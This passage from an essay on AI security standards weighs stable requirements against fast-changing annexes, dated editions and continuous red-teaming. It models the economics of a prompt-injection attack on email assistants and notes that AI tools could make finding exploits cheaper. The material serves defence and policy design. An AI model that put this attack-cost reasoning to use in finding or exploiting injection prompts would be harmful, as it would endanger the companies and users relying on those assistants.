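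Better rules for testers would help. In interviews and a workshop for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked specifications for high-quality red teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. The need for a common definition of success is clear even without the experts' ranking.

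#### A stable core with a fast annex

Drafters can put lasting requirements in one document and current attacks in another. *Characterizing Security and Privacy Teaching Standards for Schools in the United States* (2025) recommends a similar division for school curricula, separating enduring principles from examples that change quickly, and mentions prompt injection as a topic that may change. NIST already does this in part, having added a profile for generative AI without rewriting its risk framework.

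Private standards can add requirements that are updated quickly. Trout and colleagues regard ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as foundations, to which AIUC-1 and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI add detailed controls. Trout and two co-authors work for the company that owns AIUC-1. They disclose this and list the standard's disadvantages, including that it is "something of a moving target".

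This design gives up either authority or consensus. If the annex is only informative, a company can ignore it and still conform. If it is binding, the annex's editor can change companies' duties without a vote, which is the same problem that an undated reference to ATLAS raises. In Europe, the Commission would probably also have to assess a new binding annex before it could support a presumption of conformity.

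*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests a compromise in which an open project develops the text quickly and a standards body later ratifies it by consensus. It cites the internet's TCP/IP protocols, which developed openly and quickly and overtook the more formal OSI standards. Until a standards body ratifies the text, though, a company has to guess which parts will survive. The internet's engineers also had an easier test than security committees have. They could see whether two computers connected, while a company may not notice for months that its defence has stopped working.

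#### Dated editions

A contract can name a dated edition, such as version 5.1.0 of ATLAS from November 2025. The supplier then knows exactly what to cover, and an auditor can check it years later, but the buyer gives up protection against attacks that emerge after that edition. If a standard changes every quarter, a company certified in January could be three editions behind by December.

To keep pace with attackers, AIUC-1 repeats its performance tests every quarter. This keeps the evidence current but makes certification a continuing expense, which is harder for a ten-person company to bear than for a bank. A cheaper option is to print the edition and test date on the certificate and let the buyer judge whether they are recent enough.

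#### Monitoring and updating continuously

NIST presents Vassilev's proof as a reason to abandon "one and done" security. It recommends that red teams constantly look for new adversarial prompts, that developers update the guardrails against what the teams find, and that the organisation prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have.

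A fast response can make up for imperfect defences. Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 to find a prompt that works on many companies' email assistants, and each victim is worth $500. The attacker needs 40 victims to break even. If the companies share a warning and update their assistants after the first ten, the attacker loses $15,000, even though every assistant was vulnerable at the start.

The calculation changes if AI makes the search cheaper. Vassilev compares new adversarial prompts to "zero-days", software flaws known only to the attacker, which often took a state's resources to find and exploit. Trout and colleagues describe Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit such flaws on their own. If finding a prompt cost only $2,000, the same ten victims would bring a profit of $3,000. Red teams could use the same tools, but to prevent a profit they would have to find the prompt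 and install a fix before the attacker reached a fifth victim.

Continuous updating makes a one-time certificate much less meaningful, because the auditor examined a version that may no longer be running. People in the industry interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) questioned whether a checklist completed at one point in time suits AI systems, and the study calls for ongoing assessment. An update can also reopen an old weakness, so a company has to repeat its earlier tests as well as run new ones.

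Continuous work can still be auditable if the standard sets deadlines. A requirement might read: "The provider shall test the deployed system every month against newly published attacks. It shall correct each failure within 14 days or disable the affected function, and shall repeat all earlier tests after each correction." An auditor can check every part of this from dated records. But a provider with careless testers will find no failures and meet every deadline, so the standard should also require an outside team to attack the system from time to time.
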